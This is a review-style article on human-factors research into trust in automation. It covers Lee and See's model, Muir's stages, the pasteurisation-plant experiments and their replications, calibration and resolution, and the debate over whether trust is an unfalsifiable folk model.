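# Conceptual and computational models of trust in automation

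## Trust, reliance and two ways of modelling them

Research on trust in automation is part of human factors, the field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. It examines how people who supervise automatic systems, such as pilots using an autopilot or operators in a control room, decide when to leave a task to the machine and when to take over. Researchers explain that decision partly by how much people trust the machine, and since the 1980s they have built models of how this trust arises, changes and affects what people do.

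Automation means technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. This definition follows Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, on which much later work builds. The review opens with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost any benefit the controllers could have brought.

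### Trusting a machine and using it

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the automation or acting on its output, whatever the person thinks of it.

Trust and reliance usually go together, but a driver with a navigation app can have one without the other. On her ten-minute trip to work, she trusts the app completely but leaves it off, because typing in the address takes longer than the app could save. A month later, she is in a foreign city at night and no longer trusts the app, because it has sent her into two dead ends. She follows its next instruction anyway, because she has no map and cannot read the street signs. Lee and See describe the first kind of case when they write that trust guides reliance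 without fully determining it, because an operator may trust the automation but lack the time to engage it, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit.

Some researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party rather than as an attitude, and a few define it as the vulnerable state itself. If trust is the act of following the app, then the driver in the foreign city trusts it by definition, and her trust can't explain why she follows it. A model that separates attitude from behaviour can offer trust as an explanation, and that explanation can turn out to be wrong. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that trust and reliance generally correlate positively, but that the strength of the link between operators' trust ratings and their behaviour varies widely. Workload,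 risk and the machine's performance also affect whether operators rely on it.

Trustworthiness is how well a machine actually does what a person needs it to do. Calibration is the match between the person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness. Too much trust is overtrust and too little is undertrust. Calibration can be drawn as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, but it is hard to measure because the two axes have no common unit. A driver who rates her trust at 80 out of 100 does not necessarily expect the app to be right four times in five. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, also concede that the field has no standard notion of "automation capability" and that a single number for it would be hard to estimate in a complex system.

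The last basic term, self-confidence, is a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the automation. The driver has plenty of it on the way to work and almost none in the foreign city. Researchers often ask about it alongside trust because an operator who doubts the machine may doubt his own ability even more.

### One idea as a sentence, an arrow and an equation

A conceptual model describes factors and the links between them in words or a diagram. A computational model expresses the links as equations or an algorithm, so that given inputs produce a definite output. For example, either kind of model can express the idea that a failure lowers trust.

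A conceptual model of trust can be a single sentence, such as "When a machine fails, people trust it less." This gives the direction of the change in trust, but not its size or what happens afterwards. It can still be wrong. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite experiments in which faults did not necessarily reduce trust when people knew about them beforehand. An author who learns of this will probably change the model by adding "unexpectedly" to the sentence.

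As part of a diagram the idea might look like this, with a minus sign for a lowering effect and a plus sign for a raising one:

failure → (−) trust → (+) reliance

The arrows run from the failure to trust and from trust to reliance. No arrow runs directly from failure to reliance, so the diagram, read strictly, also implies that a failure that does not change trust should not change reliance. Many researchers who draw such diagrams never say whether they left out an arrow to deny a direct effect or because they did not consider one, so a reader who wants to test the diagram has to guess.

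For the equation, let trust run from 0 to 100, and let the outcome of each use count as 100 if the machine works and 0 if it fails. An invented rule could then be:

new trust = old trust + 0.3 × (outcome − old trust)

Under this equation, someone whose trust starts at 80 drops to 80 + 0.3 × (0 − 80) = 56 after a failure. One success raises it to about 69 and a second to about 78, so two successes do not quite repair one failure at this level. A failure always removes 30 per cent of current trust, so people with high trust lose more points than people with low trust. Trust also lags behind events, which researchers call inertia. The equation has no term for how serious the failure was or whether anyone had warned of it, so using it means assuming that these factors can be left out. Each of these implications can be tested, though most are probably false in detail.

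The equation does not explain the 0.3. The number might represent memory, caution, or no mental process at all.

### Four questions for a model of trust

The same four questions apply to any model of trust in automation, conceptual or computational: what causes what, how researchers measure the factors, what result would count against the model, and how well it predicts new data.

A causal model of reliance may not need to include trust. Lewis and colleagues observe that most research relates a machine's reliability to how much people use it, often without measuring trust. They argue that adding trust between the two is worthwhile only if it improves predictions, which requires that something besides reliability affect trust. Knowing what the machine is for or how it works might do so, but the evidence for such factors has mostly consisted of correlations between questionnaire answers and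 use. These correlations are weak evidence about causes, because people who use a machine more also see it working more often, and may trust it for that reason.

Measuring trust requires an operationalisation, a rule that turns an abstract factor into something a researcher can record. Trust is a latent variable, which means researchers can't observe it directly and infer it from ratings, behaviour or bodily signals such as skin conductance. Collecting ratings interrupts the task, and bodily signals are hard to interpret outside the task in which they were recorded. Behaviour takes no extra effort to collect, but it also reflects workload, risk and habit, and it is circular to infer trust from reliance and then use that trust to explain the reliance. According to Lewis and colleagues, most researchers wrote a new questionnaire for each study and used it because it looked sensible, without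 the validation that psychologists expect of scales for trust between people.

Critics cited by Lewis and colleagues call trust in automation an unfalsifiable "folk model". If an operator keeps the automatic controller running after it has failed, a defender of the model can say that she still trusted it. If she later reports low trust, the defender can say that she was too busy to switch. When both explanations are allowed, no behaviour counts against the model. Its author can avoid this by fixing the measure of trust beforehand and naming the pattern of ratings and behaviour that would refute the model. This is easier with a model stated as an equation, but possible with one stated in words. Lewis and colleagues think that later research has begun to answer the critics, but they still ask for studies that examine the different effects together in one task with comparable measures.

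### Fitting old data and predicting new data

A good-looking number misleads readers most easily on the last of the four questions. Fitting a model means choosing its parameters, such as the 0.3 above, so that its output comes close to data already in hand. Predicting means fixing the parameters first and then comparing the output with data not used to choose them. Researchers call this a held-out test.

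Comparing the invented rule with an alternative shows why the difference matters. In the alternative, trust falls by a flat 20 points after each failure and rises by 10 after each success. The table applies both rules to one failure and two successes, for a person who starts with high trust and one who starts with low trust.

| Rule | Start | After the failure | After one success | After two successes |
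|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent rule, high trust | 80 | 56 | 69 | 78 |
| Flat rule, high trust | 80 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| 30 per cent rule, low trust | 30 | 21 | 45 | 61 |
| Flat rule, low trust | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

For the trusting person, the two rules never differ by more than four points, which is less than the noise in ratings. A researcher who had studied only trusting people could therefore report an excellent fit for either rule. The rules differ clearly only for the wary person, where they end 31 points apart. Adding parameters makes a good fit even weaker evidence, because a flexible enough equation will fit the noise too. Gao and Lee, who chose the values in their own model partly by searching for a good fit, acknowledge that a good fit is not a sufficient test because it doesn't show how flexible the theory is.

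Held-out tests also vary in difficulty. The easiest uses later trials by the same person, a harder one uses new people, and a still harder one uses a new machine with a different pattern of faults.

In *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, a 2020 overview, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass found that most modellers had validated their models by showing that they could replicate data from human experiments. Conventions vary by field. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) excluded any model that came solely from a regression on trust ratings in an earlier user study, unless a second study had validated it. They reasoned that a model that exists only after the interaction cannot help a robot make decisions during it.

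Hussein and colleagues also describe a modeller, Clare, who did test his predictions on new people. His computational model simulated operators who supervise several unmanned vehicles. In the model, operators with low initial trust intervened more often, which improved performance because the task needed interventions. In the experiment, Clare primed some people to trust the automation less and others to trust it more. Performance did not differ between the groups, and the people with lowered trust made significantly more errors. Lowered trust had the predicted advantage over heightened trust only among frequent video gamers.

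Clare attributed this to workload, arguing that gamers had the spare capacity to intervene often and the others did not. He may well be right, but his model already included a penalty for high workload, so the penalty may have been the wrong size. His explanation also needs testing on new data, because he proposed it after seeing the results. Another of his predictions failed too, but that failure was less informative. The model implied that raising operators' expectations would improve performance, and Clare tried to raise them by showing people a graph of their progress beside that of high performers. Performance did not improve, probably because the graph frustrated people and lowered their expectations. If so, the experiment did not test the prediction, since it never raised expectations.

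### A suspected trade-off

Gao and Lee wrote in 2006 that existing models of trust in automation suffered from a trade-off between quantifying predictions and including a plausible psychological basis, a point they took from a 1999 review by Moray and Inagaki. In their account, conceptual models describe how trust changes in terms a psychologist would recognise but give no numbers, while regression and time-series models give numbers but are mainly statistical summaries of the data they were fitted to. The unexplained 0.3 is an example of a number without a psychological basis.

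Gao and Lee had an interest in drawing the contrast sharply, since they were introducing a model that they offered as having both virtues. The term "trade-off" also makes a stronger claim than that the few models of the time had one virtue or the other. It suggests that a modeller can gain more of one only by accepting less of the other. A single model that predicts new data well, and whose terms stand for mental processes with independent support, would refute that stronger claim. Labelling a term "trust" does not provide such support, and a conceptual model without numbers may still be mistaken about the mind. Whether the claim holds depends on the models that researchers have built, from Muir's stages of trust to recent work on AI advice.

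### The pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray's experiments on how trust develops, Lee and Moray's time-series model, and Gao and Lee's model of switching between automatic and manual control all draw on versions of the same laboratory task, a simulated pasteurisation plant. The plant is a microworld, a simplified simulation of a real system used in controlled experiments.

*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020), a replication of Muir and Moray's work, gives the fullest description of the task. The operator sits at a screen showing a diagram of vats, pipes, a pump and a heater. Raw milk flows into a main vat, and the pump drives it through the heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes on to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and is discarded, while cooler milk returns to the main vat to be reheated. The operator tries to pasteurise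 as much milk as possible without emptying the main vat, because an empty vat shuts the plant down.

In this version the operator always sets the flow and temperature of the heating steam by hand, and only the pump has an automatic mode. She can switch that mode on or type in pump rates herself. Other versions automate more. The experiments in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) had three automatic controllers. The orange juice version behind Gao and Lee's model has three control points (the feedstock pump, the steam pump and the heater). Each four-minute trial starts in automatic mode, and the operator can take over at any time. This version also has the time lags and feedback loops of a real plant, so a change of setting does not take full effect at once.

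Experimenters introduce faults into the machinery, the display or both. In Jieun Lee's replication, the pump either ran at the rate the operator set, ran 10 per cent faster, or varied at random around the target. The display was either accurate, 10 per cent too high, or randomly wrong. With both constant errors, an operator who sets a rate of 100 gets 110 and sees 121 on the display. Gao and Lee used data collected from 24 people over three days, in which the faults affected either the automatic or the manual control. Each of the last two days began with six trials without faults, followed by ten in which the faults grew.

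Operators rate their trust after a run or a trial. Lee and Moray's first experiment used a scale from 1 to 10, and Jieun Lee's replication used a line 100 millimetres long. In some experiments, operators also rate their self-confidence. The computer records output, manual actions and reliance, measured as the share of time that the plant or pump spends in automatic mode.

The simulated plant's great advantage is that the experimenter sets the faults and therefore knows how trustworthy the automation is at every moment, which hardly anyone knows about an autopilot or a paper mill. But the operators have little at stake, so the plant creates little of the vulnerability to which Lee and See's definition ties trust. Spoiled milk lowers the operator's score, and Lee's first twelve participants were male students paid a fixed fee per session.

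## Muir's stages of trust and the experiment that contradicted them

Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) used the pasteurisation plant to test a theory of trust in machines that Muir had outlined in 1987 and set out more fully in 1994. She built it from two theories of trust between people. The sociologist Barber had described what people expect of those they trust, and the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had described how the basis of trust changes as two people get to know each other.

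### From people to pumps

Barber (1983) held that trust involves three kinds of expectation. People expect the natural and moral order to persist, so they assume that physical laws will hold tomorrow and that strangers will mostly behave decently. They expect others to be technically competent in their roles, as a patient expects of a surgeon. They also expect people in certain positions to put others' interests before their own, which Barber called fiduciary responsibility.

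Rempel and his colleagues (1985) proposed that trust in close relationships grows in stages. It starts with predictability, when one partner has seen enough of the other's behaviour to anticipate it. Dependability follows, as trust shifts from particular acts to the partner's character. Faith comes last and goes beyond the evidence, because it concerns situations the couple has never faced.

Muir crossed the two theories in a grid, which Jieun Lee reproduces in her thesis. In simplified form, with only the physical part of persistence, it reads:

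| Expectation | Predictability of acts | Dependability of dispositions | Faith in motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Events obey natural laws | Nature is lawful | Natural laws will stay the same |
| Technical competence | The machine behaves predictably | The machine has a dependable nature | The machine will stay dependable |
| Fiduciary responsibility | The machine behaves responsibly each time | The machine has a responsible nature | The machine will stay responsible |

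The cells overlap more than the layout suggests. Faith in a machine's competence is the belief that it will stay dependable, which requires believing that it is dependable now. Separate measures of the columns should therefore correlate.

### An equation without numbers

Muir's definition makes trust a composite of Barber's three expectations, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues write as a sum:

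trust = expected persistence + expected competence + expected responsibility

A plain sum lets one expectation make up for another. Suppose a patient rates one surgeon 9 out of 10 for skill and 1 for putting patients first, and another surgeon 5 for each. The sum gives both surgeons the same trust, although most patients would probably avoid the first. Muir also proposed a hypothetical regression that allows the expectations to interact. With P for persistence, C for competence and R for responsibility, it is:

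trust = B0 + B1·P + B2·C + B3·R + B4·P·C + B5·P·R + B6·C·R + B7·P·C·R

The term C·R is 9 (9 × 1) for one surgeon and 25 (5 × 5) for the other. The effect of that difference on trust depends on the coefficient B6, but Muir didn't set a value for B6 or any other coefficient. The equation therefore fits both an operator whose trust depends heavily on responsibility and one whose trust doesn't depend on it at all.

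Several terms also had no measure, and persistence is the worst case. Natural laws do not vary from one pump to the next. If P is the same for every operator in an experiment, the equation becomes:

trust = (B0 + B1·P) + (B2 + B4·P)·C + (B3 + B5·P)·R + (B6 + B7·P)·C·R

Only the four sums in brackets can then be estimated, and B1 could not be estimated on its own however much data that experiment produced. The questionnaire used in the pasteurisation plant had no question about persistence.

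So Muir's theory remained conceptual, even though she wrote it as an equation. The invented 30 per cent rule is crude, but it calculates a new level of trust after a failure. Muir's equation does not specify how a faulty pump changes an operator's expectations, and without coefficients it cannot calculate trust from those expectations.

The stages did yield a testable prediction. Among new operators, the best predictor of overall trust should be how predictable they rate the machine. As they gain experience, their ratings of dependability should become the best predictor, and eventually their ratings of faith. The best predictor here is the rating that varies most closely with trust from one operator to the next, which need not be the highest rating. In 2023, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues still presented this order as something that Muir and Moray had shown.

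### Six operators

Muir and Moray reported two experiments, which go back to Muir's work in the 1980s. The one that Jieun Lee later replicated had six participants, all male engineering students, who could earn a bonus. They trained for at least seven sessions, until they scored 80 per cent, and then ran nine versions of the plant, one for each combination of three kinds of pump control and three kinds of display. They rated the pump on scales that included competence, responsibility, predictability, dependability, faith and overall trust.

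Many of Muir and Moray's findings fit the theory. Trust depended most on perceived competence, and it fell at any sign of incompetence, even one that did not affect the plant's output. Random errors reduced trust more than constant ones. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component but not to an independent component. Operators used automation more and monitored it less when they trusted it.

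The order of the stages came out backwards. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, dependability came next, and predictability last.

This result contradicts Muir's prediction, but it is weak evidence for the reverse order. If Muir and Moray took one set of ratings from each operator at each point, as Jieun Lee did when following their method, each regression had six data points for three predictors. With six people, an observed correlation of 0.9 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.99, which is far too wide to rank three correlated predictors.

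The wording of the questions was a further problem. In Jieun Lee's version of the questionnaire, the dependability question is how far the operator can count on the pump to do its job, which is nearly the same as the overall question of how far the operator trusts the pump. The responsibility question is whether the pump does the task it was designed for and maintains the volume in the system. That wording covers little of Barber's fiduciary duty, and a pump could get the highest rating on it by being competent.

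Jieun Lee ran the experiment twice more, with twelve male students and then with twelve engineering students, half of them women. She excluded the data from operators who let the vat run empty.

| | Muir and Moray | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators analysed | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Best predictor after first training | Faith | Dependability | Dependability |
| Best predictor after last training | Dependability | Dependability | Faith |
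| Best predictor in the fault-free plant | Predictability | Dependability | Dependability |
| Time in automatic mode | 12% | 64% | 27% |

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classifies the published version of the first replication as failed. The replication did not reproduce the order that Muir and Moray had observed, nor did it show the order that Muir had predicted.

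In Jieun Lee's first replication, dependability alone accounted for between 86 and 92 per cent of the variance in overall trust at every point. Lee suggests that dependability matters more now because people have grown used to automation. That may be so, but the questions about dependability and overall trust were worded almost identically, which would produce the same result in any decade. In the original experiment, competence predicted trust better than responsibility did. The first replication reversed that order in eight of the nine plants, but the two ratings correlated at 0.79 overall and at up to 0.97 in a single plant, so the reversal probably means little.

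The results only partly supported the link between trust and use. The correlation between trust and time in automatic mode was 0.31 in the first replication, but in the second it was 0.09, which was indistinguishable from zero.

### Levels instead of stages

Lee and See accepted in 2004 that the original result contradicted Muir's prediction, and they tried to keep her three factors by giving up the fixed order. They treated predictability, dependability and faith as levels of explanation that correspond to three reasons a person can trust a machine: what it has done (its performance), how it works (its process) and why someone built it (its purpose). Which one matters first depends on what the person has been told or has seen. A couple usually starts with behaviour and learns about motives slowly, whereas a new operator often reads a manual that states what the machine is for before the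 machine has done anything. Muir and Moray's operators had read such a description, so faith came first.

The idea also fits cases that a fixed order cannot. Lee and See cite Zuboff's 1988 field study, in which workers adapting to new technology followed Muir's order, basing their trust first on trial and error, then on understanding and finally on faith. They also cite research on virtual teams, in which all the types of trust appeared at the start.

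In the original experiment, however, faith predicted trust, meaning that operators with more faith in the pump also trusted it more. Lee and See's account explains this finding only if operators believed the manual to different degrees and this difference drove their trust. If all six operators had believed the manual equally, their faith would have been high but would not have predicted their trust.

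It is also doubtful that the faith question measured trust in the pump's purpose. The question was whether the pump could cope with other system states in the future, and an operator can know exactly what a pump is for and still doubt that. A simpler possible explanation for the early result is that an operator who has barely used the pump has to guess both how it will cope in the future and how trustworthy it is, and an optimist will guess high on both.

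The new account, as Lee and See stated it, is mostly a harder theory to refute rather than a better one. It can explain faith coming first by pointing to the manual, and predictability coming first by assuming that the operators had more experience than information. Jieun Lee's trainees also began with a detailed manual, but dependability came first for them, which ought to count against the account. A defender can reply that students in 2018 already knew about other machines, and nothing in the account rules out that explanation.

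Still, the account has an advantage over the stage theory, which implies that changing the information should not change the order. If information sets the order, an experimenter should be able to change it this way.

### Changing what people know

Jieun Lee ran something close to such a test with 56 people in a driving simulator. All learned that the automated car would sometimes hand back control. Half also learned why this could happen, such as fog blocking a sensor, and what the warning would look like. Right after the instructions, dependability and faith predicted trust in the less informed group, while predictability, dependability and faith all predicted it in the better informed group. Lee concluded that knowledge changes how trust forms.

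The results do not support much of a difference between the two groups. Taken alone, predictability accounted for 41 per cent of the variance in trust among the better informed drivers and 45 per cent among the others, so it was slightly less closely tied to trust in the group where it supposedly mattered more. It was kept as a predictor in only one group because of the method, stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time and keeps those that improve the fit enough. Small chance differences in correlation can determine which predictors are kept. The thesis also prints the same question for faith as for dependability. If this is not a misprint, the regressions could not have separated the two. Both groups also had the same description of what the system could do, so the experiment did not vary information about purpose, on which Lee and See's explanation of early faith depends.

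A proper test would give new operators different information about the same pump. One group would read what the pump was designed to do, another would see a log of its past runs, and a third would learn how its controller works. Half of each group would get a favourable version and half an unfavourable one, such as a log with few errors or many. Everyone would then run the same plant with the same faults, rating their trust before the first run and after each session. The experimenters would need new questions to measure the three factors without paraphrasing "do you trust it?", and would have to state beforehand which information belongs to which factor.

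If Lee and See are right, the favourable description of purpose should raise trust by raising faith, the favourable log should raise it through predictability, and the best early predictor of trust should differ between the groups. The groups should then converge over the sessions as they all see the same pump at work. If Muir's stages are right, predictability should be the best early predictor in all three groups. If faith is the best early predictor in all three, that would suggest that the order in the original experiment was real but did not depend on the manual.

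The test would need far more people than any of the pasteurisation studies had. It would need about 160 people in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 in one group from 0.7 in another. Comparing the average trust of people who got favourable information with that of people who got unfavourable information would take fewer people if the effect were large. It would also give direct evidence of cause, which a ranking of correlated ratings cannot.

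## Lee and See's conceptual model of trust and reliance

Lee and See replace Muir's stages with three reasons for trust (performance, process and purpose) and place them in a larger model. Information about a machine shapes a person's beliefs about it, and those beliefs shape trust. Trust combines with other attitudes to form an intention to use the machine or not, and the person usually acts on that intention. Whether she relies on the machine then determines much of what she sees it do, which in turn changes her beliefs. The model is meant to explain both misuse, in which people rely on automation that is not up to the task, and disuse, in which they reject automation that would have helped.

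### From information to reliance

The three kinds of information are connected. For example, an operator at the pasteurisation plant can infer something about the pump's process from its performance, since a long run of good batches suggests that the controller's method is sound. According to Lee and See, trust is more stable when it rests on several kinds of information than when it rests on one. Trust declines when these kinds of information conflict, such as when a manager's actions don't match his stated intentions.

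In the model, operators process this information in three ways. In the analytic process, the operator reasons from the evidence, for instance by counting faults and weighing the consequences of each. In the analogical process, she puts the pump in a category or goes by its reputation. In the affective process, she reacts with a feeling, such as unease when the pump does something unexpected. Lee and See hold that trust is ultimately a feeling, to which the other two processes contribute, and that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse.

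A machine's reputation affects how people respond to it. In an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, people responded more slowly to warnings when there were false alarms, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted the delay. The evidence that feelings matter comes mostly from outside research on automation. Lee and See cite gambling experiments in which healthy people, before they recognised the risk, showed a change in skin conductance ahead of risky choices and began to avoid them. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason, but they showed no such bodily response to a large loss and gambled much worse. These experiments are good evidence that feelings guide decisions under risk, but little evidence of how much feelings matter to an operator with a log of the pump's faults in front of her.

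In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of a website depended heavily on features such as fast responses, a street address and photographs of the organisation. But a street address could add credibility by evoking a feeling or by placing the site in a category, because real firms have addresses. Lee and See's model includes no rule for telling which process was at work.

The rest of the chain comes from the psychologists Fishbein and Ajzen, who separated beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Other factors affect each link. Workload, perceived risk and self-confidence affect the intention, while lack of time or a mistake in setting up the machine can stop the operator from carrying it out.

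Self-confidence has the best support among these influences. Kantowitz and colleagues found that a navigation aid's errors lowered trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be badly wrong. Liu, Fuld and Wickens gave people automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, but people still had more confidence in themselves.

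Separating the links helps a designer choose a remedy. If operators distrust a good controller, better information may help. If they trust it but can't engage it in time, they need a faster way to engage it, and more information might slow them down. Experimenters also have to ask what the operator meant to do, because trust and reliance alone don't show whether a mismatch between them arose before or after the operator formed an intention.

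### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Appropriate trust has three aspects in Lee and See's model. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability. Later researchers have used the term loosely, and *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) describes trust calibration as "heterogeneously defined and measured". Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

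Suppose Anna and Ben each look after the same four machines on a bottling line. Suppose also that a trust rating of 70 means that the person expects the machine to succeed 70 per cent of the time, although this interpretation is rarely justified.

| Machine | Success rate | Anna's trust | Ben's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 95 | 90 | 68 |
| Capper | 75 | 75 | 66 |
| Labeller | 55 | 55 | 64 |
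| Packer | 35 | 40 | 62 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 65 |

On average, both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose each succeeds 60 per cent of the time by hand, knows this, and automates any machine they trust above 60 per cent. Anna automates the filler and the capper and does the other two jobs herself, for an average success rate of 72.5 per cent. Ben's trust has poor resolution, so he makes the same choice for all four machines. He automates them all and gets 65 per cent. If both succeeded 70 per cent of the time by hand, Anna would make the same choices and reach 77.5 per cent, while Ben would automate nothing and get 70 per cent.

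But Ben's flat ratings don't prove that his resolution is poor. He ranks the machines correctly, and he may avoid the ends of rating scales. If he also rated his self-confidence at 65, he would automate the filler and the capper and do exactly as well as Anna. A researcher therefore needs to see both his ratings and his choices.

Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the automation or a particular moment. An operator with high functional specificity trusts the packer's sorting mode but distrusts its stacking mode. An operator with high temporal specificity trusts the packer less in the ten minutes after a restart, if that is when it jams. The terms overlap, because someone who regards the whole line as one system could describe Ben's flat ratings as low functional specificity. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a single question about trust in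 "the system" cannot measure either kind of specificity.

### How a small difference grows

The most distinctive part of the model is the feedback loop from reliance to information. Lee and See argue that a slight difference in initial trust can lead one person to use the automation and another to work by hand, after which the difference in their trust grows.

Suppose two new operators, Clara and David, both rate their self-confidence at 50 and use the automatic pump only if they trust it more than that. The automatic pump works nine times in ten. Clara's trust starts at 52 and David's at 48, a difference that a rating scale would barely detect. Clara switches the automatic pump on. If it works three times in a row, the invented 30 per cent rule raises her trust to 66, then 76, then 84. David runs the pump by hand, so he never sees how the controller performs, and his trust stays at 48. A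 visitor to the plant a week later would find one operator who always uses the automation and one who never does, and might well attribute the difference to personality.

Lee and See suggest that trust like David's might even decline. The loop does not explain why it would, since he has seen no failures. Practice could improve his manual control, but that would raise his self-confidence without changing his trust.

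The argument has a gap. If the pump fails on Clara's first attempt, her trust drops to 36 and she joins David in manual control. A later failure is less likely to make her switch, but two in a row lower even complete trust from 100 to 49. If operators who switch to manual control never return, everyone eventually ends up in manual control under this rule. Something must therefore shield Clara from failures or bring people back to automatic control. Lee and See mention that operators monitor highly trusted automation less, so Clara may miss occasional faults and keep trusting it, which sustains her reliance but makes the system less safe. They also note that operators sometimes accept lower output to find out how the automation behaves. Experimenters can also return people to automatic control, as in the orange juice plant, where every trial started in automatic mode.

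The argument also depends on what the automation does. An operator can see how a pump controller performs only by handing over the pump, but she can observe a system that highlights possible targets on a screen while ignoring its suggestions and checking the raw image herself. So the split between Clara and David should appear with the pump controller and shrink or vanish with the highlighting system. It should also shrink if David gets a display of what the controller would have done. Both predictions follow from the diagram without any numbers, and either could turn out to be wrong.

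Lee and See's evidence for the loop is less direct. Fox and Boehm-Davis found that people whose automation was unreliable at first trusted and used it less even after it improved. The loop could explain this if people had stopped using the automation, but slow learning or a lasting first impression could also explain it, even if people had watched the automation throughout.

Trust and reliance influence each other in the diagram, so correlations between them are weak evidence about causes. Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues (2025) write in *Trust in Automation (TiA)* that a large portion of the research still treats trust as static and the influence as running in one direction.

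Lee and See's conceptual model does not give the sizes of the effects it describes. The diagram does not show whether a gap of four points in initial trust is enough to separate two operators or whether it takes forty. It also does not specify how long trust takes to respond to a fault, which Lee and Moray estimated from plant data, or when an operator switches modes, which Gao and Lee later put into equations. Some studies suggest that trust falls steeply once reliability drops below a certain level, but the estimates Lee and See collected put that level at 90, 70 and 60 per cent. They conclude that it depends heavily on the system and the context. That is reasonable given such different estimates, but a designer whose system is 80 per cent reliable still cannot tell whether it falls below the threshold.

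### Advice for designers

Lee and See present their design advice as tentative. The table summarizes it and pairs each item with the part of the model that best supports it.

| Advice | Part of the model |
|---|---|
| Aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust | Calibration |
| Show the automation's past performance | Performance information |
| Show intermediate results, and simplify the algorithms | Process information |
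| Show what the automation is for and where it applies | Purpose information |
| Train people in its reliability, mechanisms and intended use | All three kinds of information |
| Be careful with human features such as a conversational voice | Analogical and affective processes |
| Help people recognise situations that affect capability, and show how past performance varied with them | Context and temporal specificity |
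| Train people in how situations affect the automation | Context and temporal specificity |
| Give automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions | Link from intention to reliance |
| Evaluate trust by calibration, resolution and specificity | The three aspects of appropriate trust |
| Consider what people learn about the automation from others, and correct gossip in training | Organisational context and analogical process |
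| Allow for individual and cultural differences in evaluation and training | Individual and cultural context |

The warning about human features is well founded, because designers can easily increase trust by changing the display without changing the machine. In one study Lee and See cite, people trusted a system that pointed out targets more, and relied on it more, when the images were more realistic. In another, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the advice came with detailed pictures.

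Following the advice to simplify an algorithm makes it easier to understand but may make it less capable. Lee and See call this a trade-off between trustable and trustworthy automation, and suggest that the simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice. The model can't be used to identify those cases, because that would require knowing how much a given gain in understanding improves reliance.

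No item specifically covers the feedback loop, which is odd given how much of the model depends on it. A natural addition would be to show people who have switched to manual control how the automation would have performed. A log of past performance does this only if it keeps recording while the automation is off.

### The folk-model charge

In the same year as the review, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued in *Human factors and folk models* that concepts like trust are folk models. They said such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad notion into measurable specifics. They added that the models cannot be falsified and are easily extended to situations they were never meant to cover. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of people to stop checking automation that seems to work. They wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and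 more on the characteristics of human performance.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending three constructs: trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, with help from computational models, and that all three are distinct from performance. They also argued that a construct is not a statement of fact, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is falsifiable. The word "trust" alone is indeed neither true nor false, but we can still ask whether the statements researchers make with it are falsifiable.

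The two sides still disagree. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, call the 2004 critique "thoroughly debunked" by the 2008 reply. They also cite a meta-analysis by Endsley of 243 studies of situation awareness, in which 89 per cent of the studies with objective measures found that these predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. This counters the doubt that situation awareness predicts anything, but it doesn't transfer to trust, which researchers mostly measure with ratings and which need not improve performance, since trusting a bad machine makes performance worse.

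Relabelling is easiest to find in accident stories, such as the one that opens Lee and See's review, in which pilots, "trusting the ability of the autopilot", failed to intervene as it crashed their Airbus A320. The only evidence Lee and See give of that trust is the failure to intervene, so the explanation is circular.

Lee and See's model has the advantage of defining trust separately from reliance and dividing it into parts. Lee and Moray found that operators' trust in a controller was distinct from their self-confidence. In an earlier experiment, they found that changes in the plant's performance affected ratings of the performance dimension more than ratings of process or purpose. These results indicate that the terms are not synonyms. But the boundaries between the parts are unclear. Lee and See sort the terms of 14 earlier works, such as "loyalty" and "tactfulness", under performance,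 process and purpose, yet they count predictability as performance in their text and as process in one row of their table. If researchers can choose which heading a question belongs to after seeing the results, they can explain away the failure of almost any prediction about the headings.

The criticism that the model can't be falsified is mostly fair when applied to the diagram as a whole, because a defender can blame a mismatch between trust and reliance on the many other influences it includes. *Model evaluation in human factors and ergonomics (HFE) sciences* (Poornikoo and Øvergård, 2023) compared models of trust against a common set of criteria and reached a similar conclusion. It found conceptual models valuable for identifying causes but hard to turn into measurements, and therefore hard to test.

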